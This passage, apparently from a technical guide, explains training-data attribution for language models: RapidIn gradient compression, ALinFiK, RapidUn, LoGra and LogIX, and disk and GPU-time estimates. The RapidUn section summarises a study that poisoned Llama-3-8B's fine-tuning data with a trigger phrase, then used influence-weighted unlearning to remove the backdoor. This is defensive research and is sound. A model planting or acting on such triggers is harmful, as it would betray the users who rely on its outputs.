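| `RapidGrad_K` | 65,536 | numbers per RapidGrad |
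| `shuffle_lambda` | 20 | number of shuffles |
| `save_to_grads_path` | off | whether the program saves the gradients |
| `max_length` | 512 | maximum length in tokens |
| `top_k` | 1,000 | number of top-ranked examples in the output |

Compression and saving are both off by default, so a configuration file that leaves them out will not build a store of RapidGrads.

With the default of 65,536 numbers, the typical error for gradients of length one is the 0.004 calculated earlier, and halving that error takes four times as much disk. But RapidIn scales each layer's gradient to length one separately, so the full gradient is longer than one. With L layers, the highest possible score is L and the typical error is 0.004 × L.

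This makes it hard to detect an influence confined to a few layers. Rank-16 LoRA adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B consist of 448 small matrices. If each counts as a layer, the score's typical error is 1.75, while a perfect match in one matrix adds only 1 (calculated). *Select or Project?* (2026) compresses each of the 113 components of a 1.2-billion-parameter model separately. This lets a user look at one component without the noise from the others, but the total score is no more accurate at equal storage.

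Li and Li found that rescaling the compressed vectors to length one as well improves the estimate and takes little compute. For two unit vectors with cosine ρ, this reduces the variance of the estimate from about (1 + ρ²)/k to (1 − ρ²)²/k, where k is the number of groups. At a cosine of 0.95 and 65,536 groups, the typical error falls from 0.0054 to 0.0004 (calculated). RapidIn's layer-wise normalisation already gives all full gradients the same length, so the rescaled scores would still estimate the same ranking. A user could also rescale the vectors in a finished store. Rescaling would help to put near-copies of a query in the right order, but it makes almost no difference when ρ is close to zero, as it is for most training examples.

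### The full gradient has to fit in memory

A RapidGrad is small, but making one takes a lot of GPU memory. RapidIn shuffles the whole gradient at once, so the gradients of all layers have to be in memory together before compression starts. For the model in *Select or Project?*, one gradient takes up about 4.7 GB, in addition to the model's weights and the intermediate results of backpropagation.

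In *ALinFiK*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured RapidIn's peak memory use on one 48 GB GPU. It needed 9.5 GB for Qwen2-0.5B, 19.3 GB for Llama-3.2-1B and 40.8 GB for Gemma-2-2B, and ran out of memory on Llama-3.1-8B. Going by the sizes in the models' names, that is about 20 GB per billion parameters. At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B would have needed about 160 GB.

LoRA largely removes the problem. The 448 adapter matrices in the example above have 42 million parameters, so their gradient takes 84 MB in half precision, and compressing it to 65,536 numbers is only a 640-fold reduction (calculated). The original weights still have to be in memory, but huawei-lin's code can load them at four bits per parameter, which for 8 billion parameters means about 4 GB instead of 16 GB (calculated). The code can also move gradients to the computer's main memory, which it does by default for queries but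 not for training examples. Lin and colleagues ran RapidIn on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, where TracIn and influence functions ran out of memory.

### Scores for a single word

Users often want to explain one word of an answer. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the highest-scoring training examples for the whole sentence may be other short statements about capitals, which explain the sentence's form but not the mistake.

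RapidIn can also estimate influence on individual tokens. The gradient of an answer is the average of its tokens' gradients. To explain the word "Sydney" in an answer, RapidIn uses only the gradient of the loss on that word, given all the words before it. If a word consists of several tokens, RapidIn adds their losses together first. It then compresses the gradient and compares it with the training gradients already stored, so they don't have to be computed again. The scores show which training examples would make "Sydney" more likely at that point in the sentence. In the published code, token-wise scores are off by default, and the setting `cal_words_infl` turns them on.

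These scores can differ greatly from the score for the whole answer. For example, suppose a model has one layer with two parameters, and the gradients of an answer's two tokens are (3, 0) and (0, 1). The whole answer's gradient points in the direction (3, 1), which becomes (0.95, 0.32) after normalisation. A training example with gradient (0, 1) scores 0.32 for the whole answer, 0 for the first token and 1 for the second. If the user cares about the second token, the score for the whole answer understates this example's influence, because the first token's gradient is three times as long. Normalised token scores also do not add up to the score for the whole answer.

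A word's score depends on the words before it. If an answer begins "The city with the famous Opera House is", "Sydney" is the obvious next word, so its gradient will probably be small and lead to examples about the Opera House. Only the scores for the earlier words will reveal the training examples behind the strange opening. Token-wise scores also don't show which part of a training example mattered, because the store contains only one vector per example. To find out, a user would have to recompute separate token gradients for the few top-ranked examples.

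### Using several GPUs

Caching and retrieval can both be split across GPUs because each training example's RapidGrad and score are computed independently of other examples. During caching, each GPU has its own copy of the model and processes a share of the training data. During retrieval, each GPU compares the query with a share of the cached RapidGrads, and the CPU collects the scores. Adding GPUs speeds up both stages but does not reduce the memory each GPU needs, so a model too large for one GPU still needs LoRA, fewer bits per parameter or offloading.

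All GPUs have to use the same shuffles and signs in both stages. If the query's signs differ from those in the store, the program will still produce a ranking, but the scores will be random numbers around zero. An easy check is to use a training example as a query. It has a cosine of 1 with itself in every layer, so it should come first unless the data contain exact copies. The test file in huawei-lin's repository includes one unchanged training example that can be used for this check.

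### ALinFiK: predicting scores from the text

Two later methods from the same group build on RapidIn. One of them, ALinFiK, is meant for companies that sell or select training data and want to know which examples will help a model before anyone trains on them. Pan and colleagues begin with a score called LinFiK, the average dot product between a training example's gradient and the gradients of a set of queries. They compute it with RapidIn's compression. Because the model has not yet trained on the data, they have to assume that gradients at this stage resemble those at the end of training.

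Pan and colleagues offer mixed evidence for this. Their proof treats the effect of curvature on the gradient as negligible, which is close to assuming the result. They also found that in Pythia models of four sizes, by step 50,000 of 143,000, an example's gradient had a cosine of nearly 1 with its gradient at the previous checkpoint. However, small changes in direction can add up. If the cosine were 0.95 over each of 12 intervals and the changes were in unrelated directions, the first and last gradients would have a cosine of only 0.54 (calculated). A direct comparison of early and final gradients would have been more convincing. They measured the lengths of gradients more directly, checking at 20 checkpoints which example in each of 500 pairs had the longer gradient. For most pairs, the answer hardly ever changed.

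ALinFiK then replaces most of the gradient computations with a small text model:

1. Compute LinFiK scores for a random sample, here 5,000 of 57,000 examples.
2. Train BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to predict the score from the text of an example.
3. Use BERT to score the whole data set.

The test data contained 5,000 planted examples that began with "Howdy!", and the queries began the same way. Pan and colleagues counted how many planted examples each method ranked in its top 5,000.

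| Model | LoGra | RapidIn | ALinFiK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 3,512 | 3,142 | 3,310 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | out of memory | 3,272 | 3,564 |
| Gemma-2-2B | out of memory | 2,967 | 3,035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | out of memory | out of memory | 3,753 |

ALinFiK does better than RapidIn even though it learned from scores of the same kind, probably because BERT smooths out the noise in individual scores. All the planted examples share an opening word, which a text model can easily learn to recognise from a few hundred cases. Influences with no such visible sign would be a harder test.

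Pan and colleagues report that ALinFiK needs 1.8 GB of GPU memory and 0.2 hours, while RapidIn needs 9.5 GB and 6.3 hours on the smallest model. But ALinFiK's figures are the same for all four models, including one with 8 billion parameters, whose weights alone would not fit in 1.8 GB. The figures evidently leave out computing gradients for the 5,000 sampled examples. At RapidIn's speed, that would take about 0.6 hours for Qwen2-0.5B and 2 hours for Gemma-2-2B (calculated). ALinFiK still saves a lot of time, but it needs a GPU with enough memory to compute gradients for the original model. BERT's predictions apply only to the set of queries used to compute the sampled scores, so a new set requires computing new gradients and training BERT again.

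### RapidUn: using scores to unlearn

*Unlearning* means removing the effect of certain training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. A common method trains the model to make the unwanted examples less likely and some good examples more likely, weighting every example equally. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) instead uses influence scores to set the weights.

RapidUn fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on instruction data in which about 10% of the examples were poisoned so that a trigger phrase in the prompt led to an irrelevant science-fiction answer. The unlearning method got only about 40 of the poisoned examples (the *forget set*) and three times as many clean ones (the *retain set*). It computes the influence of every example in the two sets on every other. A forget example gets a high weight if it strongly supports other forget examples but does not support the retain examples,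 and the weights in the retain set follow the same logic. RapidUn limits how far any weight can be from the average so that a few extreme scores cannot dominate. It then updates only the LoRA adapters.

| Method | Triggered prompts that still got a poisoned answer |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 84.4% |
| Equal weights | 25.3% |
| Weights based on the loss (LoReUn) | 21.4% |
| RapidUn, influence within each set only | 16.3% |
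| RapidUn | 15.3% |
| Retraining without the poisoned data | 5.0% |

Equal weights already produce most of the improvement, but influence scores help noticeably more, and they outperform weights based on the loss. Nearly all of the gain comes from influence within each set. The influence of one set on the other adds only one percentage point.

Zhao and colleagues attribute their influence score to RapidIn, but the formula they give is different. They scale the gradient of each token to length one, take the dot product of every token in one example with every token in the other, and average the results:

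influence of i on j = (1 / TᵢTⱼ) Σₜ Σᵤ ĝᵢ,ₜ · ĝⱼ,ᵤ

Here Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the numbers of tokens, and ĝᵢ,ₜ is the normalised gradient of token t in example i. The original RapidIn adds up the token gradients and then normalises each layer. For an example with token gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), the original gives (0.95, 0.32), while the new formula gives (0.5, 0.5), so the first token no longer dominates. Liu and Yang normalise individual tokens for the same reason.

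The change also affects how examples compare. All gradients have the same length in the original, but in the new version an example's average gradient is short if its tokens' gradients point in different directions. With 400 unrelated tokens, its length would be about 0.05 (calculated), so long and varied texts tend to score lower.

The double sum equals the dot product of the two examples' average normalised gradients, so the program needs only one vector per example, which it could compress and store like any other gradient. Computing that vector is harder. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as needing "a single forward-backward pass", but an ordinary backward pass returns the sum of the token gradients, so the individual gradients can no longer be normalised. The formula needs either a separate backward pass for each token or special code that keeps the token gradients apart. For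 a large training set, this would make logging much slower than in the original RapidIn.

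## Projecting gradients during backpropagation with LoGra

RapidIn has to build the full gradient of an example before compressing it. The gradient of a weight matrix is a product of much smaller vectors that backpropagation computes anyway. In LoGra, Choe and colleagues compress those vectors instead, so they never have to build the full gradient.

### Two short vectors per token

A *linear layer* multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If the input for token t is x_t, the output is Wx_t. During the backward pass, the training code computes δ_t, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, because it needs δ_t to carry the error back to earlier layers. Over a text of T tokens, the gradient of the weights is

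G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a matrix containing the product of each entry of δ_t with each entry of x_t. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, x_t and δ_t together have 8,192 entries for each token, but their outer product has 16.8 million (calculated).

LoGra gives each layer two small projection matrices, P_i for the inputs and P_o for the output gradients, with k_i and k_o rows. It projects x_t and δ_t separately, takes the outer product of the results and adds up over the tokens:

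(P_oδ₁)(P_ix₁)ᵀ + … + (P_oδ_T)(P_ix_T)ᵀ = P_o G P_iᵀ

The two sides are equal because P_i and P_o are the same for every token, so they factor out of the sum. The right-hand side is a projection of the full gradient G. If G is flattened into one long vector, the projection matrix is the *Kronecker product* P_i ⊗ P_o, whose entries are the products of every entry of P_i with every entry of P_o. LoGra is therefore an ordinary linear projection whose matrix is restricted to this form.

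A layer with four inputs and four outputs is enough to check this. Suppose a text has two tokens, and we want to reduce the 4×4 gradient to 2×2. The projection matrices contain random signs (leaving out the constant that keeps lengths right on average):

- P_i has rows (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1).
- P_o has rows (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
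| Output gradient δ | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 1) |
| Projected input | (−1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Projected output gradient | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Outer product, by row | (−2, 6), (0, 0) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) |

The sum of the two outer products has rows (−3, 5) and (1, 1). This is LoGra's answer.

The slow route first builds the full gradient, whose rows are (1, 0, 2, 0), (−1, 2, 0, 2), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying it on the left by P_o gives the rows (2, −1, 3, −1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), and multiplying that result on the right by P_iᵀ gives (−3, 5) and (1, 1) again.

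The outer product has to be computed for each token before summing over the tokens. Summing the projected inputs and the projected output gradients first and then multiplying the sums would give (0, 4) and (0, 4), which is wrong.

### What the factorisation saves

For a batch of b examples, a dense projection from n parameters to k numbers takes on the order of bnk multiplications. If the weight matrix is roughly square and both dimensions are reduced by the same factor, LoGra projects vectors of about √n entries down to about √k, which takes on the order of b√(nk) multiplications. The memory for per-example gradients also falls, from the order of bn to bk.

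These formulas leave out the length of the text. LoGra projects every token, whereas a dense projection is applied once per example, after summing over the tokens. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and k = 4,096, a dense projection takes 69 billion multiplications per example. LoGra takes 0.53 million per token, or 271 million for a text of 512 tokens, about 250 times fewer (calculated). It adds roughly 1% to the computation in an ordinary training step.

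Text length also changes the estimate in GraSS, where Hu and colleagues equate the compute for a dense projection with 4,096 further epochs. Their estimate treats each example as a single token. With 512 tokens per example, backpropagation takes far more compute, so the dense projection is equivalent to about 2.7 epochs (calculated). That is still a lot of compute, but memory is the harder obstacle.

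With k at about 4,000, LoGra replaces the 128 TB projection matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model with small matrices totaling about 1 GB, according to Choe and colleagues. For Llama-3-8B, the total is 0.67 GB (calculated). The model's 224 attention and feed-forward matrices have 2.6 million inputs and outputs in total, so 64 projection rows on each side make 168 million numbers, at four bytes each.

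Here k is the number of values kept per layer. A training example compressed this way has 224 × 4,096, or about 918,000 values, 14 times as many as a default RapidGrad (calculated). Comparing the two methods at "k = 4,096" and "k = 65,536" is therefore misleading without defining k for each.

This saving can reduce accuracy. Suppose two examples feed the same input of length one to a layer, but their output gradients are unrelated, so the true dot product is zero. The projected inputs also match, so the estimate depends on the projection of the output gradients to 64 numbers. Its typical error is about 1/√64, or 0.125, compared with 0.016 for a dense projection to 4,096 (calculated). Inputs are plausibly similar when texts share a language, format or template. If the inputs are unrelated too, the two errors are multiplied together, and LoGra is about as accurate as the dense projection.

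In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for influence scores with curvature. Under their guarantee, halving the error takes four times as many numbers with a dense projection but sixteen times as many with a factorised one, because each of the two small projections has to be accurate by itself. They argue that this gap is inherent in the method, not a product of a loose proof.

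### A bottleneck that stays at zero

LoGra does not need a custom backward pass. Choe and colleagues attach three small layers in a row to each linear layer: an encoder containing P_i, a bottleneck B, and a decoder containing P_o (transposed, in the notation used here). The layer's output becomes

Wx + P_oᵀ B P_i x

B starts at zero, so the added path changes neither the model's outputs nor the errors passed back to earlier layers. But the gradient with respect to B is not zero. By the chain rule, it is the sum of (P_oδ_t)(P_ix_t)ᵀ over the tokens, which is exactly the projected gradient, so any framework with automatic differentiation can compute it.

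Without the bottleneck, this architecture would be the same as LoRA's. LoRA trains its added matrices, while LoGra keeps the encoder and decoder fixed and records the bottleneck's gradient without applying it. If an optimiser updated B, later gradients would be computed on a different model.

The original weights can stay frozen during logging, so automatic differentiation doesn't need to compute their gradients, which account for about a third of the computation in a normal training step (calculated). Logging an example with LoGra can therefore take less compute than training on it.

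### LogIX

Choe and colleagues wrote the software package LogIX for LoGra. It adds attribution to a user's existing training code, whereas older packages such as Captum and TRAK are used through their own interfaces. The researchers chose this design because training code for language models usually depends on tools that split the work across GPUs, and those tools often conflict with highly abstract interfaces.

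LogIX relies on PyTorch *hooks*, functions that PyTorch runs whenever data pass through a chosen layer. A user works through these steps:

1. Choose the layers to log with `watch`.
2. Add the encoder, bottleneck and decoder with `add_lora`.
3. Choose what to save and which statistics to collect with `setup`.
4. Wrap the forward and backward pass of each batch in a `with` block that also supplies an identifier for each example.
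5. Call `finalize`, which combines the statistics and writes the remaining data to disk.

For a query, the user runs the model inside the same kind of block and calls `compute_influence_all` on the saved gradients. The logix-project repository also integrates with Hugging Face Transformers and PyTorch Lightning. In these integrations, `lora=True` turns on the projection and `hessian="raw"` selects the curvature matrix without further approximation. The repository is licensed under Apache 2.0 and lists support for mixed precision, gradient checkpointing, compiled models and models split across GPUs.

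Much of the engineering in LogIX concerns reading and writing gradients on disk. LogIX stores gradients in memory-mapped files, which avoid an extra copy between the operating system and the program. It reads the gradients in order, since every query needs all of them, and loads the next block while the GPU scores the current one. During logging, it writes one batch while the model processes the next. LogIX can also move a layer's curvature statistics to main memory when the layer is not in use, though this may slow logging.

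Some details in the published examples affect the scores:

- The sample code for language models watches only linear layers with "mlp" in their names. Anyone who copies it leaves out the attention matrices, although Choe and colleagues cite evidence that a subset of layers does not capture an example's full influence.
- The same code adds up the loss over tokens. With an average over the whole batch instead, each example's gradient would depend on how many tokens the other examples in its batch happened to contain.
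- It uses the text of an example as its identifier, so exact duplicates share one.
- The commands printed in the paper differ from those in the repository, which warns that the package is under active development. The repository is the safer guide.

### Curvature inside the projected space

For each layer, LoGra averages the outer product of every projected training gradient with itself. The result is a Fisher matrix F with only k rows and columns. The score adds up the layers:

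score = Σ q̃ᵀ (F + λI)⁻¹ g̃

where q̃ and g̃ are the projected gradients of the query and the training example in one layer, and λ is that layer's damping. The program collects F during logging and inverts it once. For each query, it multiplies q̃ by the inverse and then needs only dot products with the stored gradients.

Treating each layer separately assumes that layers do not interact, but it keeps the curvature matrices small. With k = 4,096, each matrix takes up 67 MB at four bytes per entry, and the 224 matrices for Llama-3-8B take up 15 GB. Doubling both k_i and k_o makes the gradient store 4 times larger and the curvature matrices 16 times larger (calculated).

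Within a layer, LoGra uses the whole projected matrix. EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation behind the most accurate estimates without stored gradients, assumes that a layer's curvature has a simple structure based on separate statistics of the inputs and the output gradients. Choe and colleagues think that avoiding this assumption partly makes up for what the projection loses. The two methods also estimate different Fisher matrices, because LoGra's F uses the actual training labels, while standard EK-FAC draws labels from the model's predictions.

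LoGra and EK-FAC also differ in how much damping they use, although Choe and colleagues set it by the same rule for both, at 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of the curvature matrix. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the average squared length of a gradient, which a random projection preserves on average. To get the mean, this sum is divided by k, the number of projected dimensions, for LoGra, and by n, the number of weights in the layer, for EK-FAC. For a layer with 16.8 million weights and k = 4,096, LoGra therefore gets about 4,096 times as much damping (calculated). When the two methods rank examples differently, the damping may be a cause as well as the projection.

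### Random or PCA initialisation

The simplest option is to fill P_i and P_o with random numbers, which requires no information about the data. Choe and colleagues also tried choosing them by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They first average xxᵀ over the layer's inputs and δδᵀ over its output gradients, which gives two matrices. The rows of P_i are the top k_i eigenvectors of the first matrix, and the rows of P_o are the top k_o eigenvectors of the second.

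The idea comes from K-FAC, which approximates the layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of these two averages. If that holds, each eigenvalue of the curvature is the product of an input eigenvalue and an output eigenvalue, so keeping the largest of each should preserve the directions of highest curvature. PCA needs an extra pass over at least a sample of the data before logging can start.

PCA gave better results than random matrices on two image models but worse results on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect the cause is their version of K-FAC, which was designed for simple networks that apply each weight once per example. A language model applies the same weights to every token, so the gradient of a text is a sum over tokens, and its curvature includes products between different tokens. K-FAC may therefore have picked the wrong directions, so they used random matrices for all the larger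 language models.

This kind of PCA can also miss important directions because the projection has to keep every combination of the chosen input and output directions. Suppose the largest input eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and the largest output eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 4. Keeping two directions on each side retains the products 1,000, 500, 10 and 5, but drops the product of 100 and 4, which is 400.

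Heo and colleagues also point out that K-FAC derives its directions from separate statistics of inputs and output gradients, so these directions need not match the main directions of the gradients themselves. They prove that if the future queries are unknown, the best k numbers to store come from PCA on gradients already multiplied by the inverse square root of the damped curvature. "Best" means the smallest worst-case squared error over all queries of a fixed size, averaged over the training examples. Choosing directions from the data is therefore sound in principle, and the poor result on GPT-2 comes from how LoGra chose them.

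### Does projection act like damping?

Any compression discards information, and Choe and colleagues offer an argument for why influence scores survive it. They start with the eigenvectors e_j of the curvature matrix and their eigenvalues λ_j, and write each gradient as a sum of terms c_j√λ_j e_j. Substituting this into the damped influence function gives

influence = Σ [λ_j / (λ_j + λ)] c_j(training) c_j(query)

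If the curvature matrix is the average of ggᵀ, the average squared size of a gradient along e_j is λ_j, so c_j² averages 1 in every direction. Without damping, all directions would matter equally on average. With damping, a direction whose curvature is ten times the damping term λ keeps 91% of its weight, and one whose curvature is a tenth of λ keeps 9% (calculated). Because damping already gradually suppresses low-curvature directions, a projection that removes them completely should do little further harm.

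The derivation also assumes that query gradients are distributed like training gradients. Choe and colleagues justify this by saying that the model itself wrote the query text. This justification is less convincing when a chat model's answer is compared with raw web pages, or when a person wrote the query text.

The larger problem is that the argument supports PCA, while the experiments on large language models used random matrices. A random projection keeps an equal share of every direction on average and mixes them together, so it does not select high-curvature directions.

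The toy model from the earlier sections shows the difference. Its curvature is 8.1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, and example B matters because it is the only example that uses the second direction. The table shows what happens to the calculated scores when a projection reduces the two parameters to one number.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, no damping | 0.37 | 20 |
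| Damping of 1 | 0.33 | 1.82 |
| Keep only the high-curvature direction | 0.37 | 0 |
| Random signs (+1, +1) | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Random signs (+1, −1) | −0.37 | 0.12 |
| Average over random signs | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Keeping only the high-curvature direction gives A the right score and B a score of zero, as very selective damping would. With random signs, the projected curvature is 8.1 + 0.1 = 8.2 whatever the signs, so the average scores are the plain dot products, 3 and 2, divided by 8.2. This ranks A above B, because mixing the directions loses the separate curvatures that put B ahead. Averaging over random projections does not remove this error, although it does remove the error in a projected dot product.

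A random projection still has a damping effect. Every stored number contains a little of the curvature from all directions, which acts like extra damping on that number. The effect grows as fewer numbers are stored, and changing λ afterwards cannot remove it. In the extreme case, LoGra's ranking approaches that of a plain dot product. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues, in the comparison described earlier, found a much smaller advantage for LoGra over dot products on OLMo-3-7B, where they compressed the gradients more heavily than on GPT2-small.

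A better justification for random matrices comes from the theory of Hu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on GraSS. Without damping, a random projection preserves all the scores exactly if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, and below that it can give no guarantee on relative error. In a large model, that rank is often close to the number of training examples, so compression would hardly be worthwhile. With damping, k only has to exceed a multiple of the *effective dimension*,

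d = Σ λ_j / (λ_j + λ)

which adds up the same weights that appear in Choe and colleagues' formula. High-curvature directions count as nearly one each, and low-curvature directions as nearly zero. Damping makes errors in the low-curvature directions harmless, so the projection needs only enough room for the rest. Damping is thus a condition for random projection to work, and the projection is no substitute for it.

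Hu and colleagues tested this on three small image classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples. The errors began to fall as predicted once k was about as large as d, but k had to be 10 to 100 times d to get close to the best achievable agreement with retraining. At that ratio, LoGra with k = 4,096 would allow an effective dimension of only 41 to 410 per layer (calculated). LoGra may need an even larger k relative to d, because the tests used projections that were not factorised. These numbers can't be safely applied to a language model without measuring its eigenvalues.

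More damping usually makes the projection look more accurate, because it leaves less to preserve, but it can make the scores less useful. In the same tests, agreement with retraining was usually best at an intermediate λ. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest first choosing λ on a small validation set with a large k, then finding the smallest k that works at that λ. They also acknowledge evidence from *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that low-curvature directions may be important for predicting the effect of removing an example. If so, a projection can preserve the damped score and still miss influences like B's.

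Random projection can also make training examples appear influential when they are not. A query's gradient may have a component that no training example shares. This component doesn't affect the scores from the full influence function, but a random projection mixes it with directions found in the training gradients, which adds noise to the scores. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. It is largest for queries unlike anything in the training data, which are often the ones a user most wants explained.

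### How LoGra and RapidIn differ

Choe and colleagues designed LoGra to work for pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They contrast it with earlier methods that depend on LoRA and so apply only to fine-tuning. They did not have Llama 3's pretraining data, so they searched a billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public dataset, assuming that most of it had been used to train Llama 3. RapidIn also accepts full models, but the example published by huawei-lin uses LoRA.

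RapidIn can optionally score individual words of an answer. With LogIX, the user writes the query's loss function and can restrict it to chosen tokens. This is useful when a few odd tokens dominate a query. In one of Choe and colleagues' tests, Pythia-1.4B put a random web address in its answer, and two of the top three results were blocks of image links. LoGra's normalisation could not prevent this because it corrects for training examples with large gradients but doesn't change the mix of tokens in the query.

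| | RapidIn | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| When compression happens | after backpropagation, on all layers joined together | during backpropagation, layer by layer |
| Full gradient formed | yes | no |
| Projection | shuffling, random signs and group sums | two small matrices per layer, random or from PCA |
| Curvature | none | one Fisher matrix per layer, inverted after projection |
| Normalisation | each layer scaled to length one before compression | division by self-influence at query time |
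| Token-level scores | built-in setting for words in the query | through a query loss that the user restricts to chosen tokens |
| Training setting | mainly fine-tuning, with LoRA in the published example | pretraining and fine-tuning |

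## Estimating GPU time and disk space

A gradient store takes GPU time to fill, disk space to keep, and time to read for every batch of queries. Short formulas can estimate all three in advance. Published measurements agree closely with the formula for disk space. The formulas for time are rougher because they depend on disk speed and on how well the program uses the GPU.

### Disk space

The size of the store is

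disk space = examples × numbers per example × bytes per number × checkpoints

For each example, RapidIn stores a RapidGrad, which contains 65,536 numbers by default. LoGra stores k_i × k_o numbers per example for each logged weight matrix. We can check these sizes against five published stores, each covering a single checkpoint.

| Store | Examples | Numbers per example | Bytes per number | Calculated size | Reported size |
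|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, GPT2-small | 232,585 | 1,327,104 | 2 | 575 GiB | 574.9 GiB |
| LoGra, Llama-3-8B | 1.95 million | 917,504 | 2 | 3.58 TB | 3.5 TB |
| LoGra, Qwen2-0.5B | 57,000 | 688,128 | 4 | 157 GB | 159 GB |
| RapidIn, Qwen2-0.5B | 57,000 | 65,536 | 2 | 7.5 GB | 7.5 GB |
| TrackStar, 8 billion parameters | 365 million | 65,536 | 4 | 96 TB, or 87 TiB | 87 TB |

The reported sizes come from Li and colleagues for GPT2-small, Choe and colleagues for Llama-3-8B, Pan and colleagues for Qwen2-0.5B, and Chang and colleagues for TrackStar. The byte counts are mostly inferred from these sizes. TrackStar's size fits only if "TB" means 1,024⁴ bytes, which is 10% more than a trillion. The difference is 9 TB for a store this large, so anyone budgeting disk space should specify the unit.

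The Llama-3-8B row relies most on inferred figures. Choe and colleagues searched one billion tokens and projected each gradient to 64 × 64 numbers per matrix. They estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours for 256 queries. At its measured speed, it would process 1.94 million training examples in that time, which matches a billion tokens cut into sequences of 512. They report half precision for this test, but their appendix gives tf32, which uses four bytes per number, for all the experiments on large language models. The GPU memory use suggests that half precision is right, because logging one example at a time took 23 GB, and the weights alone would need 32 GB at four bytes per number. If all 224 attention and feed-forward matrices are logged at two bytes per number, each example takes up 1.84 MB and the whole store 3.58 TB. Logging only the 96 feed-forward matrices, as the sample code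 does, would give 3.07 TB at four bytes per number, which fits the row less well.

A sequence of 512 tokens is about 2 KB of text, so LoGra's store is roughly 900 times as large as the data it describes (calculated).

Disk space depends on the number of examples, while logging time depends mainly on the number of tokens. Splitting the same billion tokens into sequences of 2,048 would therefore shrink the store to 0.9 TB and leave the logging time about the same (calculated). The scores would be coarser, because each would cover a passage four times as long.

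For RapidIn's example run on 57,000 training examples, huawei-lin asks for at least 8 GB of free disk space, close to the calculated 7.5 GB. The size of a RapidGrad does not depend on the model, yet Pan and colleagues report 8.4 GB for Llama-3.2-1B and 9.8 GB for Gemma-2-2B on the same data. The increase is roughly one byte per additional model parameter, which would be consistent with a saved list of random signs.

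### What the 200,000-fold compression refers to

The compression ratio of more than 200,000 that Lin and colleagues report also follows from these figures. A full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 27 GB at four bytes per number, and a RapidGrad takes 131 KB at two bytes per number, which is about 205,000 times less (calculated). Storing each number in half as many bytes accounts for a factor of two, so a RapidGrad contains about 103,000 times fewer numbers than the full gradient.

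With LoRA, the reduction is only about 640-fold at equal precision, as calculated earlier. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies a similar compression to LoRA gradients of 42 million numbers each, which reduces the storage for a thousand gradients from 156.3 GB to 0.2 GB.

The compressed store is the same size in both cases, so the ratio can't be used to estimate how much disk to buy. It does indicate how much a project needs compression. Uncompressed LoRA gradients for 57,000 examples would take 4.8 TB in half precision, which fits on one server. Full gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same examples would take about 770 TB (calculated).

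### GPU time for logging

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and carrying the errors back through the layers takes two more. Computing the full gradient of the weights adds another two. This gives

logging time = c × parameters × tokens / operations per second

where c is about 4 for LoGra or LoRA and about 6 for a method that needs the full gradient. Compression comes on top.

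Choe and colleagues measured LoGra and EK-FAC on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra, small batches | LoGra, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Logging* | | | |
| Examples per batch | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1,740 and 419 | 3,430 | 4,696 |
| GPU memory | 71 GB and 80 GB | 23 GB | 79 GB |
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB |
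| *Scoring* | | | |
| Training examples per batch | 4 | 256 | 256 |
| Queries per batch | 4 | 4 | 256 |
| Pairs per second | 12.2 | 1,599.6 | 79,003.9 |
| GPU memory | 75 GB | 14 GB | 15 GB |

EK-FAC has two logging speeds because it estimates curvature in two passes. It stores the resulting statistics but no training gradients.

LoGra logs 4,696 tokens per second, or a billion tokens in 59 GPU hours (calculated). By the formula, this is 150 trillion operations per second, about half of the A100's peak speed in half precision, so better code would gain little. Logging one example at a time takes 81 hours (calculated) but only 23 GB of memory, so someone with a smaller, cheaper GPU can still log an 8-billion-parameter model.

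Logging is faster on newer GPUs. Li and colleagues used LoGra on OLMo-3-7B with one H200, which has 141 GB of memory. Logging 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, each cut off at 1,024 tokens, took 67.5 hours. That is at most 9,300 tokens per second, about twice the A100's speed (calculated). For Apertus-70B, logging 3.8 million examples of up to 512 tokens took 180 hours on two H200s.

In their measurements, a larger projection also mainly increased the disk space needed. On OLMo-3-7B, logging took 68 hours at the smallest projection they tried and 67.5 hours at the largest, although the largest store is about eight times the size of the smallest (calculated). On GPT2-small, logging time rose from 15 to 23.5 minutes, because the passes through the model are quick and writing the gradients takes up a larger share of the time.

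LoGra must also build and invert its curvature matrices, which takes longer as the projection grows. On GPT2-small, this step took one second with the smallest projection and 13 minutes with the largest, which keeps 64 times as many numbers. On OLMo-3-7B, it took at most 13.5 minutes, which is negligible compared with the nearly three days of logging.

### How long RapidIn takes

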